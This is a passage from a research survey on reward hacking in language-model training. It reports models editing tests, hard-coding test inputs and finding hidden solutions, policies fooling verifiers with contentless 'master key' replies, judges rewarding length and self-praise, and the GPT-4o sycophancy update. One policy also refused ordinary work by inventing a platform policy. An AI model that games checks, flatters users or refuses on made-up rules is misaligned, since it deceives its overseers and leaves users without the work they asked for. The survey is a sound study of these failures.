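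Leading models cheated often on realistic tasks in large projects and much less on short programming puzzles. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one set of realistic tasks but on about 3% of the matching puzzles. Some models edited the tests, and others wrote code that treated the test inputs as special cases. Stricter instructions also greatly reduced cheating. On another set of puzzles, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under the strictest. Cheating rates therefore depend on the task and the instructions as well as the model.

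Newer measurements show large differences in how often current models exploit benchmarks. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,810 passing attempts at existing benchmarks. It counted a pass as a violation only if there was evidence of a deliberate exploit that affected the grade, and kept these cases separate from passes that a weak check had let through. On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software tasks, the share of passed tasks with a violation was 24% for Claude Opus 4.7, 73% for Claude Fable 5, 11% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Many violations relied on finding the reference solution in the project's saved history.

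The settings differed across models, so the figures cannot rank them precisely. The latest models also passed fewer of the exploitable tasks, although this accounts for only about seven points of the fall between the two Fable models. Some recent models still cheat. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) found cheating on ImpossibleBench's puzzles in 21.7% of attempts by Claude Sonnet 5.5 and under 3% of those by Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

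On long tasks, neglect and cheating can look the same. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large projects, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test required both in one query. The task description already required such combinations.

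Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests were much lower. The gap tended to grow with project size. Among the worst tenth of runs, it widened by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code, though size explained only a fifth of the variation. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking. Some of it clearly was, including a 2,900-line "compiler" with the test inputs hard-coded. But much of it came from features that worked individually but didn't share information, which may be poor design rather than an attempt to exploit the tests.

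### Adding checks, hiding tests and adding a judge

The obvious remedy is to add more checks. Programs can detect many of the formatting faults that METR found, and tests that combine features can expose some of the failures in SpecBench. Gupta and Joshi report that models' pass rates on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, fell by up to 28.9% when developers expanded its tests 80-fold.

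Additional checks can also reject good work. The original tests for MBPP, another set of programming problems, accepted 15.3% of the programs that an extended version rejected. On inspection, only about half of these programs were wrong. OpenAI notes that tests from real pull requests can be too strict, because their authors wrote them to confirm one specific change, not to accept every valid solution. Small error rates also add up when a response must pass every check. Five independent checks that each accept 95% of good responses would together accept only 77%. More tests also do not help with qualities such as clear documentation, for which nobody can write a reliable test.

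In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero but also lowered performance on the ordinary tasks. Letting models read the tests but not edit them restored ordinary performance and stopped models from cheating by changing the tests, but they could still write special cases for the inputs they saw. Giving models the option to stop and report that a task was faulty cut GPT-5's cheating on one set of realistic tasks from 54% to 9%, but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Using this option in training would require rewarding justified reports, much as the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues gives an admission of ignorance a higher score than a wrong answer.

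Hidden tests and solutions can be difficult to keep secret. METR had to discard several runs because the model had found the human solution online. Luo and colleagues blocked one route to a hidden solution and found the same information was still available through another. Hidden tests also add coverage only if they test something new. The agent in METR's 2025 study never saw the tests, but its work still fell short of the maintainers' standards. If hidden tests supply the training reward, the policy can gradually learn what tends to pass them, so developers need to reserve a separate set for measurement.

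A judge can grade qualities that no program can test. Pyatkin and colleagues combined their constraint checks with a neural reward model. A response that satisfied a single constraint worth one point got a final reward of 2 if the reward model scored it above a threshold and 0.5 if not. A response that broke the constraint got 0, however good it was otherwise. A high score from the reward model therefore could not make up for a failed check, which limited the damage from the reward model's errors.

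With this reward, the AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6, close to the original 33.5. But IFBench reached only 30, so about three quarters of the earlier gain on unfamiliar constraints disappeared. The two runs used different training settings, so the judge may not account for the whole difference. Still, if two goals conflict, grading both forces a tradeoff that the narrower reward had hidden. The model can also learn to game the judge with responses that pass the check. DeepSeekMath-V2's proof grader needed a second grader for a similar reason.

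### What "verifiable" describes

Whether a check is partial depends on what the user wants as well as on the check. Checking that the sum of the primes below 20 is 77 covers everything for someone who only needs the number, but not for a student who wants to learn the method. METR notes that its two projects had unusually high standards and that many software projects have lower ones. The same tests might cover nearly everything that matters in a short script for personal use, but only part of what matters in a contribution to a large library.

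"Verifiable" therefore describes a property of the response, and it describes the whole task only when the user wants nothing else. The coverage estimates in the previous section seem too high by this standard, because Su and colleagues counted exam questions whose final answers a rule could check. Checking the final answer is enough if only the answer matters, but not if the reasoning matters too. A developer who calls a task verifiable should be able to state which property the check establishes and what else a good response would need.

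## Model verifiers that compare a response with a reference answer

Even when a user needs only the final answer, a rule check may reject a correct one. In one example from *From Accuracy to Robustness*, the reference answer is π/4 and the policy's answer is 45°, which is the same angle, but the rule checker marked it wrong. A model verifier is a language model that checks whether a response agrees with a known reference answer. It can convert radians to degrees without a hand-written rule.

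### What the verifier compares

A model verifier receives the question, the reference answer and the policy's response. It returns yes or no, which training converts to a reward of 1 or 0. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a typical prompt, with instructions to compare only the final answers, ignore superficial differences in format, and return no if the solution was unclear or incomplete.

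The verifier often needs the question as input because two equal expressions aren't always equally good answers. For example, if a problem asks for an expression in its simplest form, the verifier should reject an equivalent formula that the policy has not simplified (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *CompassVerifier*). If a reference lists several acceptable answers, the response needs to match only one.

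Model verifiers can grade many freely phrased answers that rules cannot. All the exam questions that Su and colleagues studied had reference answers, so a model verifier can at least attempt the 40% to 55% that a rule could not check. But someone still has to supply the reference, and the question must have a definite answer, which excludes tasks such as writing a condolence letter. Liu and colleagues' benchmark excludes proofs, open-ended problems and numerical answers with an unclear tolerance, because a yes-or-no verdict doesn't suit them.

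### Correct answers that rules reject

Whether a second model is worth adding depends on how many correct answers the rules miss. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang et al.) sampled several models' responses to 1,000 problems from each of four maths datasets. GPT-4o labelled each response right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer. Two people checked 1,000 of these labels and agreed closely with GPT-4o.

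The researchers tested three rule checkers on answers from a strong 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. All three had a precision of about 99% or higher. The simplest, which mostly compares text, averaged 86% recall across the four datasets, and the two that can interpret mathematical notation averaged 92% and 93%. On the hardest dataset, recall ranged from 78% to 88%. On a dataset of general science questions, it was 35%, 47% and 58%.

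Recall also fell as the policy grew stronger. Huang and colleagues explain that stronger policies solve more complex problems, whose answers rules misjudge more often. As a policy improves, a rule check therefore fails to reward a larger share of its correct answers.

### Asking a model only about the rejections

Huang and colleagues built a hybrid verifier that runs the rule check first and rewards any response that passes, because such a response is almost certainly correct. A language model then rechecks only the rejected responses and can overturn the rejection.

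The hybrid of rule check and model worked better than the model alone, which sometimes overthought easy cases. On the DeepscaleR dataset, recall was 77% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 93.5% for the rule check and 96.8% for the hybrid. Precision was 99.5% for the rule check and 98.6% for the hybrid. If 600 of 1,000 responses are correct and these rates hold, the hybrid accepts about twenty more correct responses than the rule check and about five more wrong ones.

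The researchers then used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter policy on DeepscaleR. Training with the rule check raised its average score on six maths benchmarks from 41.0 to 55.0. Training with the hybrid instead raised it to 57.3 but took 25.7% longer. Training for longer with the rule check alone did not close the gap. Gupta and Joshi report a similar gain, 2.6 to 2.8 points, for a hybrid called TinyV that adds only 6% to the time per step. TinyV's developers did not report how often its model wrongly accepts a response.

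That rate matters because a hybrid protects recall but lowers precision. It keeps every acceptance by the rules and sends every rejection to a second grader, which may be easier to fool. A nonsense response that the rules correctly reject can therefore still be accepted.

### A more accurate verifier that failed in training

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the small model in their hybrid on about 20,000 of its own judgments that agreed with GPT-4o's. On the responses that the rules had not accepted, its average precision rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%.

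During training with the fine-tuned verifier, the reward suddenly shot up after about 450 steps. GPT-4o served as an "oracle", a second grader used to check whether the policy had really improved. Its verdicts did not affect training. At each checkpoint, it graded the policy's answers to 1,000 training problems. The oracle's reward did not rise with the training reward. Towards the end of the run it fell steeply, and benchmark accuracy collapsed too.

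The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as "{", or with a long string of random characters. One problem was to add 1/10, 2/20 and 3/30, with a reference answer of 0.3. In its written reasoning, the verifier treated a lone bracket as the set {0.3}, and a set containing one number as equivalent to that number. The response contained no 0.3, so the verifier must have taken the number from the reference or its own working.

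The policy also hacked this verifier on two other training datasets. The table compares the verifier with general-verifier, which Ma and colleagues built for General-Reasoner. Each served as the second stage of a hybrid.

| Training data and test | Untrained policy | Rule check | Hybrid with general-verifier | Hybrid with the fine-tuned verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepscaleR, six maths benchmarks | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.0 | 55.6 |
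| Skywork-OR1, six maths benchmarks | 41.0 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified, science questions | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

These scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they understate the damage to a policy trained to the end. On the science questions, even the best checkpoint trained with the fine-tuned verifier scored slightly below the untrained policy.

### Large models that accept responses with no content

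Zhao and colleagues had the same problem with a verifier almost fifty times larger, Qwen2.5-72B. When they used it to train a 7-billion-parameter policy, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 separate questions, 94% of the trained policy's responses consisted only of the words "Thought Process:". The verifier judged about 90% of the policy's empty phrases correct.

The researchers then tested ten responses, which they call "master keys", on five sets of questions. The ten were a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and the word "Solution" in four languages. None contains an answer, so every acceptance is a false positive. The table shows the results alongside each verifier's accuracy on VerifyBench, a test with ordinary responses.

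| Verifier | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Contentless responses accepted, average | Highest rate for one response on one dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Verifier by Su and colleagues (7B) | 95.0% | 1.1% | 11.5% |
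| Master-RM-7B, the repaired verifier | 94.5% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B were almost equally accurate on ordinary responses, but Qwen2.5-72B accepted responses with no content more than four times as often. These figures are averages, and results vary widely between datasets. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space on 57.7% of problems in the MATH dataset but never did so on a set of questions from many subjects.

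GPT-4o's errors also matter because Huang and colleagues used it as the oracle in their experiment. GPT-4o exposed the hacking because it did not share enough of the trained verifier's weaknesses, but a policy trained against GPT-4o might have learned to exploit other weaknesses.

Qwen2.5-72B accepted the word "Solution" on 88.6% of MATH problems. If a policy solves 60% of them honestly, then under the multiplying rule from the first section, the odds of the exploit against an honest attempt grow by a factor of about 1.48 per round, and an exploit that starts at 0.1% of responses reaches about 71% in twenty rounds. GPT-o1 accepted the same word on 9.9% of these problems, so on average the exploit would receive less reward than honest attempts and die out, but this protection disappears on problems the policy cannot solve.

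Larger models were not reliably harder to fool. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate at which models accepted contentless responses rose from the smallest model to those with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion, and rose again at 32 to 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the largest models solve the problem themselves and compare the reference with their own answer, ignoring the policy's response. When they tested this by removing the question from the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's rate fell from 87.6% to zero on school maths problems, which fits the explanation. The rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on broader reasoning questions, where a verifier often needs the question to judge equivalence.

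### Written reasoning and direct verdicts

A generative verifier writes out a chain of reasoning before its verdict, while a discriminative verifier gives its verdict directly. Huang and colleagues compared the two kinds using 13 types of attack on 471 problems. The attacks included stray symbols, gibberish, false claims that the answer was correct, and instructions to ignore the original prompt.

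After fine-tuning, the generative verifier accepted 18.8% of the attacks on average, up from 12.3%. General-verifier, also generative, accepted 7.7%. The 3-billion-parameter version of xVerify, a discriminative verifier, accepted 0.4%. In a training run with xVerify as the second stage of the hybrid, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle's at every reported checkpoint up to step 550, and the policy's score on a hard maths competition was highest at the end.

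Huang and colleagues offer two reasons for the difference. A generative verifier writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and a misleading response can steer that reasoning, as the lone bracket did. A discriminative verifier gives its verdict without writing any reasoning. Training on verdicts alone may also teach a verifier to ignore superficial features of the text, while a generative verifier must learn to produce whole explanations and may pick up accidental associations between style and correctness.

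Leaving out the reasoning cannot be the whole explanation, and training for the task probably matters too. The general-purpose models in Zhao and colleagues' main test also answered only yes or no, and several were easy to fool. When the models were instead asked for step-by-step reasoning and the majority vote over five attempts was used, Qwen2.5-72B's average rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%.

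Discriminative verifiers also have drawbacks. Liu and colleagues found that xVerify failed to follow instructions when given another benchmark's prompt. Written reasoning may help with difficult comparisons. *SCI-Verifier* (2025) describes a 4-billion-parameter verifier that reasons before its verdict and was 85.4% accurate on a test of scientific answers, compared with 76.9% for the 3-billion-parameter CompassVerifier. The two models also differ in their training data, so the gap can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

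### Adding the exploits to the training data

Zhao and colleagues fixed this weakness by training a verifier to reject responses with no content. They started with the 160,000 labelled examples that Su and colleagues had used to train their verifier. They had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 of the questions, kept only the first sentence of each solution, and labelled it incorrect. These sentences typically describe an approach without carrying it out. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on all 180,000 examples to produce Master-RM-7B. None of the ten test responses appeared in the added data, so memorizing them does not explain the near-zero rates in the table.

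Most of the improvement came from the original examples. Qwen2.5-7B accepted 12.6% of the contentless responses before it was trained as a verifier, and the verifier that Su and colleagues trained from it accepted 1.1%. The added sentences reduced this to 0.1% and made more difference on the broader reasoning questions, where the rate fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. Accuracy on ordinary responses barely changed. Gupta and Joshi point out that Zhao and colleagues tested the repair only on fixed responses, not by training a policy against the repaired verifier.

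Liu and colleagues gave CompassVerifier a third verdict, "invalid", for responses that stop abruptly, repeat themselves or refuse to answer. They consider such responses especially open to reward hacking. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were noticeably worse at identifying them than at separating right answers from wrong ones. Policies trained with CompassVerifier scored higher than those trained with math-verify or the other verifiers in the study.

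### Tests on newer models

*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) tested newer open models, including Qwen3-30B and Llama-3.3-70B, and found that they still had the weakness. When the single word "Okay," replaced a wrong answer, Qwen3-30B accepted it on 50% to 87% of problems, depending on the dataset. Exploits were less effective when added to a complete but incorrect solution, with an average acceptance rate of at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma models and 27.5% for a small Llama model.

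The repaired Master-RM was not fully secure either. It accepted at least one phrase from a large new collection on 2% to 10% of the problems in each dataset. This test is stricter than measuring the average acceptance rate for ten phrases, so the figures don't show that the repair has weakened.

Li and colleagues also trained a very small policy, with 0.5 billion parameters, using Qwen3-30B as the verifier. They counted a run as collapsed if the verifier wrongly accepted at least 200 of its 8,000 outputs. Five of ten runs collapsed on MATH, and three of ten on school maths problems. Of the wrongly accepted outputs, 88% were empty. After they fine-tuned Qwen3-30B on known exploits, no runs collapsed, and the average number of wrongly accepted outputs on MATH fell from 655 to 42.

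A rule that rejects empty responses would have blocked most of these exploits. But some outputs imitated the boilerplate of a chat system, and a policy may learn to use these once empty responses stop earning reward.

Neither study tested the frontier models of 2026. The proprietary models in Zhao and colleagues' table date from 2025 or earlier, and Li and colleagues tested only open models. The table's rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a current frontier model would accept a contentless response.

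### Accuracy and resistance beyond small verifiers

Fine-tuning made Huang and colleagues' verifier more accurate on ordinary responses but easier to attack. The weakness did not show up in its accuracy score because a test set contains few of the exploits that a policy learns to produce (see the first section).

A more accurate verifier is not necessarily easier to fool. On the responses that rules had not accepted, xVerify was both more accurate than the fine-tuned verifier and much harder to fool. Large models with similar accuracy, such as Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o, can also differ greatly in how easily they are fooled. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found a similar pattern in judges of computer-use tasks that had no reference answer, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. Judges with similar accuracy scores differed in how much manipulated reasoning raised their false positives.

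Low accuracy is still a good reason to reject a verifier, though high accuracy alone is not enough to trust one. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which training with verifiers that were at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than before, while verifiers that were at least 92% accurate improved it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two rubric graders and found that exploitation showed no upward trend with the more accurate one.

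Testing a verifier on a fixed list of attacks is better, but it can also mislead. General-verifier accepted phrases from Li and colleagues' collection on fewer than 4% of problems in every dataset. But when they used it to train a policy, all five runs collapsed because the verifier generated its own answers for solutions that had stopped before giving one, an exploit that wasn't on the list. By contrast, many attacks worked on Huang and colleagues' original 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, but no policy exploited it during training.

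They suspect their policy was too weak to find the exploits. If so, the same verifier would be more dangerous with a stronger policy. But a stronger policy also earns more reward by solving problems correctly. Li and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter policy solved more problems and exploited the verifier less than their 0.5-billion-parameter policy, though it still exploited it at times. These experiments don't show which effect will dominate in larger policies. Gupta and Joshi's synthesis includes 46 studies that trained a policy. Of these, 44 used a Qwen model, and few of the trained policies had more than 32 billion parameters.

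## Holistic judges: one score for any response

Unlike a model verifier, a holistic judge doesn't need a reference answer, so it can grade responses such as condolence letters, for which nobody can write one. The two main kinds are neural reward models, which output a number directly, and generative judges, which write an assessment before giving a score.

### Learning a score from preference pairs

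From each pair of responses in its training data, a neural reward model learns to give a higher score to the one that people labelled as better, usually through the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, give the formula, where R is the network's score:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

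Suppose letter A mentions the father's love of sailing and letter B is generic, and the network scores them 1.2 and 0.4. The formula predicts a 69% chance that a person prefers A. If the person preferred A, the training loss (the negative logarithm of the predicted probability) is 0.37, and the update slightly widens the gap between the scores. If the person preferred B, the loss is 1.17, and the update pushes the scores in the opposite direction, more than twice as strongly.

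The judge's predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change them. A letter that scores 1.2 would probably be preferred to one that scores 0.4, but the score doesn't show that it is good.

The label also doesn't record why the person preferred A. If people chose the longer letter in 65% of pairs, a network given only the letters' lengths would minimise its loss by scoring the longer letter 0.62 higher. A real network is given much more than length, but it will still reward length wherever length helps predict choices that other features don't explain.

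### Writing an assessment before the score

DeepSeek's generalist reward model, DeepSeek-GRM, is a generative judge. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 27-billion-parameter version to write principles suited to the prompt, then a critique of each response, then a score from 1 to 10. Unlike a rubric grader, it receives no list of criteria and uses no formula to compute the score from its principles.

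A simple rule set this judge's reward during training. When comparing several responses, the judge received 1 if it gave the highest score to the response already labelled best, and −1 otherwise. This rule is a partial verifier, because a judge that picks the right response for bad reasons still receives full reward.

A generative judge can give the same response different scores on repeated assessments. Adding up 32 sets of scores raised DeepSeek-GRM's average on reward-model benchmarks from 67.9 to 71.0, and using a second model to discard the weaker half of the assessments raised it to 72.8. A Bradley–Terry model built on the same base model scored 68.6. The Bradley–Terry model did better than a single assessment by DeepSeek-GRM on questions with verifiable answers, 66.7 against 59.8, but worse on some other benchmarks. All these results come from fixed responses. Liu, Wang and colleagues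 left using the judge in reinforcement learning to future work.

### High coverage without any required property

Both designs return a score for any text, so they can grade nearly any task. The rule check for the sum of primes gives no reward unless the response contains 77 in the right place. A holistic judge's score depends on many features, none of them required, so a warm tone can make up for a missing fact.

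Wang and colleagues use the term "survivor features" for traits, such as length and deferential formatting, that still affect the score after training has compressed many human values into one number. These traits are often easier to produce than a better answer. For example, a policy can write a longer letter before it has learned to write a more thoughtful one.

### Length, self-praise and confident errors

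The best-documented example is length. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward model of human preferences. Qwen3-8B's average response grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a benchmark of user requests. With a reward that took length into account, its benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8 while its responses averaged 1,178 tokens, so most of the extra text was unnecessary for the improvement.

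Longer answers can still be better. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained policies to answer short factual questions. A policy trained with one judge wrote full sentences and its answers doubled in length, but it also corrected about a third of its earlier mistakes. A penalty on all added length might have prevented this gain.

Policies also learn to praise their own work. *Writing-Zero* (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on creative writing. When the reward came from an ordinary reward model, unnecessary explanation or praise of the response itself made up about 22% of the average response's length. The share was 10% for a model trained on example answers and 4.5% for a policy trained with a generative judge. The last run also used a different training algorithm, so the judge may not account for the whole difference.

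Evidence that training encourages a confident tone is less direct. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that a policy trained against a rubric grader increasingly claimed to have met the criteria, even when it had left out the required derivation. A keyword search flagged such claims in 3,082 of 4,096 responses from late in training. But the search counted explicit claims, and a response can sound confident without making any.

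Holistic judges also reward answers that merely look right. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model answer school maths problems and judge its own answers, then trained it to favour the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. After two rounds, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but accuracy remained at about 20%. The wrong answers the judge accepted were neatly structured and became shorter on average, so length can't explain this result. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and accuracy barely changed.

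Zhou had suppressed the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low. The gap between acceptance and accuracy cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so a weak policy leaves more room for hacking. When the models could reason at length, they started at 76% to 88% accuracy, and the gap was only 9 to 13 percentage points.

Some preferences are so odd that no one thinks to test for them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, this reward tended to score responses with those words higher than other responses to the same problem. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of their mentions of goblins. The habit also spread to responses without the personality, partly because OpenAI reused some of the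 model's outputs as training examples.

### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

The clearest public case of training that increased flattery is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

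The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. A thumbs-down often identifies a real fault, but users can also favour responses that agree with them. The update also changed memory and the freshness of the training data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

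An extra signal can do this even if the main one stays the same. Suppose an honest response scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.9 on user ratings.

| Weight on main signal and user ratings | Honest response | Flattering response |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 70% and 30% | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The main signal scores the honest response higher in both rows, but training with the second set of weights would favour flattery. OpenAI has not published the actual weights or a test of each change on its own, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

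The model generally did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts and are run before release. They covered maths, coding, chat and personality, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward used, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to win approval.

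Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression.

### Larger judges and judges that reason

Developers can try to make a judge harder to fool by using a larger model or by having it reason before scoring. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested both in runs of up to 1,200 steps. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large "gold" judge in place of people, in this case gpt-oss-120b. They trained smaller judges on its scores, trained policies against the smaller judges, and had the gold judge score the results.

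Every policy trained with judges that gave a score directly ended in severe reward hacking, with its reward approaching the maximum of 9 while its gold score fell. A penalty for drifting from the original model did not prevent this. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, generally let the gold score peak higher and delayed its fall. A delay is useful if training stops early enough, and DeepSeek used reward models only late and briefly when it trained R1.

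The reasoning judges had first learned from the gold judge's reasoning. Policies trained against them kept scoring higher with the gold judge, which at first looks like a success. The table compares several judges' agreement with the gold judge on fixed responses, where 100 is perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold score of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct score | 87.8 | Severe hacking |
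| 14B, direct score with a rubric for each prompt | 89.7 | Similar hacking |
| 8B, reasoning learned without the gold judge's examples | 86.0 | Similar hacking |
| 4B, long reasoning learned from the gold judge | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, long reasoning learned from the gold judge | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold judge less often than the 14-billion-parameter one did, but policies trained against it earned much higher gold scores. Agreement on fixed responses again predicted training results poorly.

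The researchers read the responses of one trained model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, and found that it had learned to game the gold judge too. When asked for 350 words on habits that lead to success, it refused, claiming that platform policy prohibited writing text. It then added a false marker for the end of the response, praised its own refusal, and made up a policy that banned this exact request. It used the same strategy in every example they inspected, more than 100 in all.

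The gold judge's instructions already contained rules against such tricks, and adding more did not help. The tricks also worked on GPT-4.1, which judges the creative-writing part of a popular benchmark, Arena-Hard-V2. The policy scored 89.6% there, above Gemini 2.5's 85.2%. The experiment shows that a second, stronger judge may fail to expose hacking, a limitation of every study that uses a model in place of people. It doesn't show that reasoning judges make long training safe.

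The evidence for a strong judge is better on short factual questions. Yue and Vance trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter policies for 120 steps, using Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a judge without reference answers. In four of six comparisons, these policies scored higher on new questions than policies trained with the answer key. But 120 steps is a short run, and Sonnet also helped decide which answers counted as right, which may have favoured the policies trained with it as judge. Answers to these questions are also either right or wrong, unlike a letter.

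The training method can make up for some of a judge's weakness. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a policy learned to fool a 1.5-billion-parameter judge by adding extra brackets and HTML tags to its maths answers. The hacking decreased when training avoided regions where the reward changes sharply. This training also allowed a weaker judge to match the results of a stronger one.

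Developers can also look for likely exploits before training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studied judges that see a reference answer. For each known exploit, the researchers multiplied how often the starting policy produced it by how often the judge accepted it. The exploit with the highest product was the first to take over in all 12 main runs where hacking occurred, while the judge's acceptance rate alone identified it in six. The researchers had planted the exploits in the policy beforehand, and the method can't find an exploit that nobody has listed.

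### Several judges with the same weakness

Using several judges should help if their weaknesses differ. Zhou tested this by accepting an answer only when judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all accepted it. In one run, the three judges unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers from a policy trained against the Qwen judge alone. That was 581 answers, compared with about 497 if the judges' errors had been independent. Shared weaknesses therefore made the result worse, but the larger problem was that each judge accepted so many wrong answers on its own.

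Training against all three judges raised the share of wrong answers that all three accepted from 41% to 73% and did not improve accuracy. A larger Qwen judge not used in the training accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%.

Averaging judges has similar limits. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a run with four evaluator models in which accuracy on school maths improved at first but fell with longer training, while the average reward kept rising. Taking the lowest score from a group of reward models is more cautious. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), this rule led to shorter responses, while responses from ordinary training and from another way of combining the models approached the maximum length.

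Judges can also share a tendency to reject good answers. Yue and Vance let their policies answer a question or say "I don't know" for half a point. One strict judge rejected eleven of twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire. On new questions, the policy then refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known before training. It still knew most of them, because it got 94% of the refused capitals right when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know". A majority vote of five equally strict judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers, and the policies trained on those votes refused 85% to 95% of the capitals.

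This loss did not show up in overall accuracy or the refusal rate. Policies trained with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge refused none of the capitals, so one much stronger judge worked better against this weakness than a vote among five weaker ones.

### Retraining the judge as the policy changes

A reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's responses move away from the data the reward model was trained on. Developers can therefore collect new preferences on the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model. Wolf and colleagues simulated four rounds of this process, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model instead of people to provide the preferences.

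In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point, but by the fourth round it stayed positive at similar distances. The best results came from training each new reward model on the preferences from all rounds so far and restarting the policy from its original version each time. Policies that continued from an over-optimised version often failed to recover, even with a newer reward model.

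Most of the benefit came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained after the fourth. The policy had only 410 million parameters and most of the reward models had 70 million, so the number of useful rounds may differ for larger systems.

New labels are expensive, so *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes retraining the reward model on the old preference pairs, with more weight on responses that the current policy is likely to write. Without any new data, this led to a higher final reward than standard training. But reweighting can't show what people think of a new kind of response, because the old pairs contain no examples of it.

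### Making the judge answer first

Judging can work well when checking an answer is easier than finding it. *RLSR* (2025) reports that models that judged their own answers to number puzzles and integrals did almost as well as models trained with formal verification. Zhou's judge failed on easier maths, apparently because of how it used the policy's answer.

When told to recompute the solution, the judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own final answer before comparing, it accepted only 1.2%, even though it could see the policy's answer throughout. In a further experiment, the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer and accepted only answers that matched its own. Used as the training reward, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

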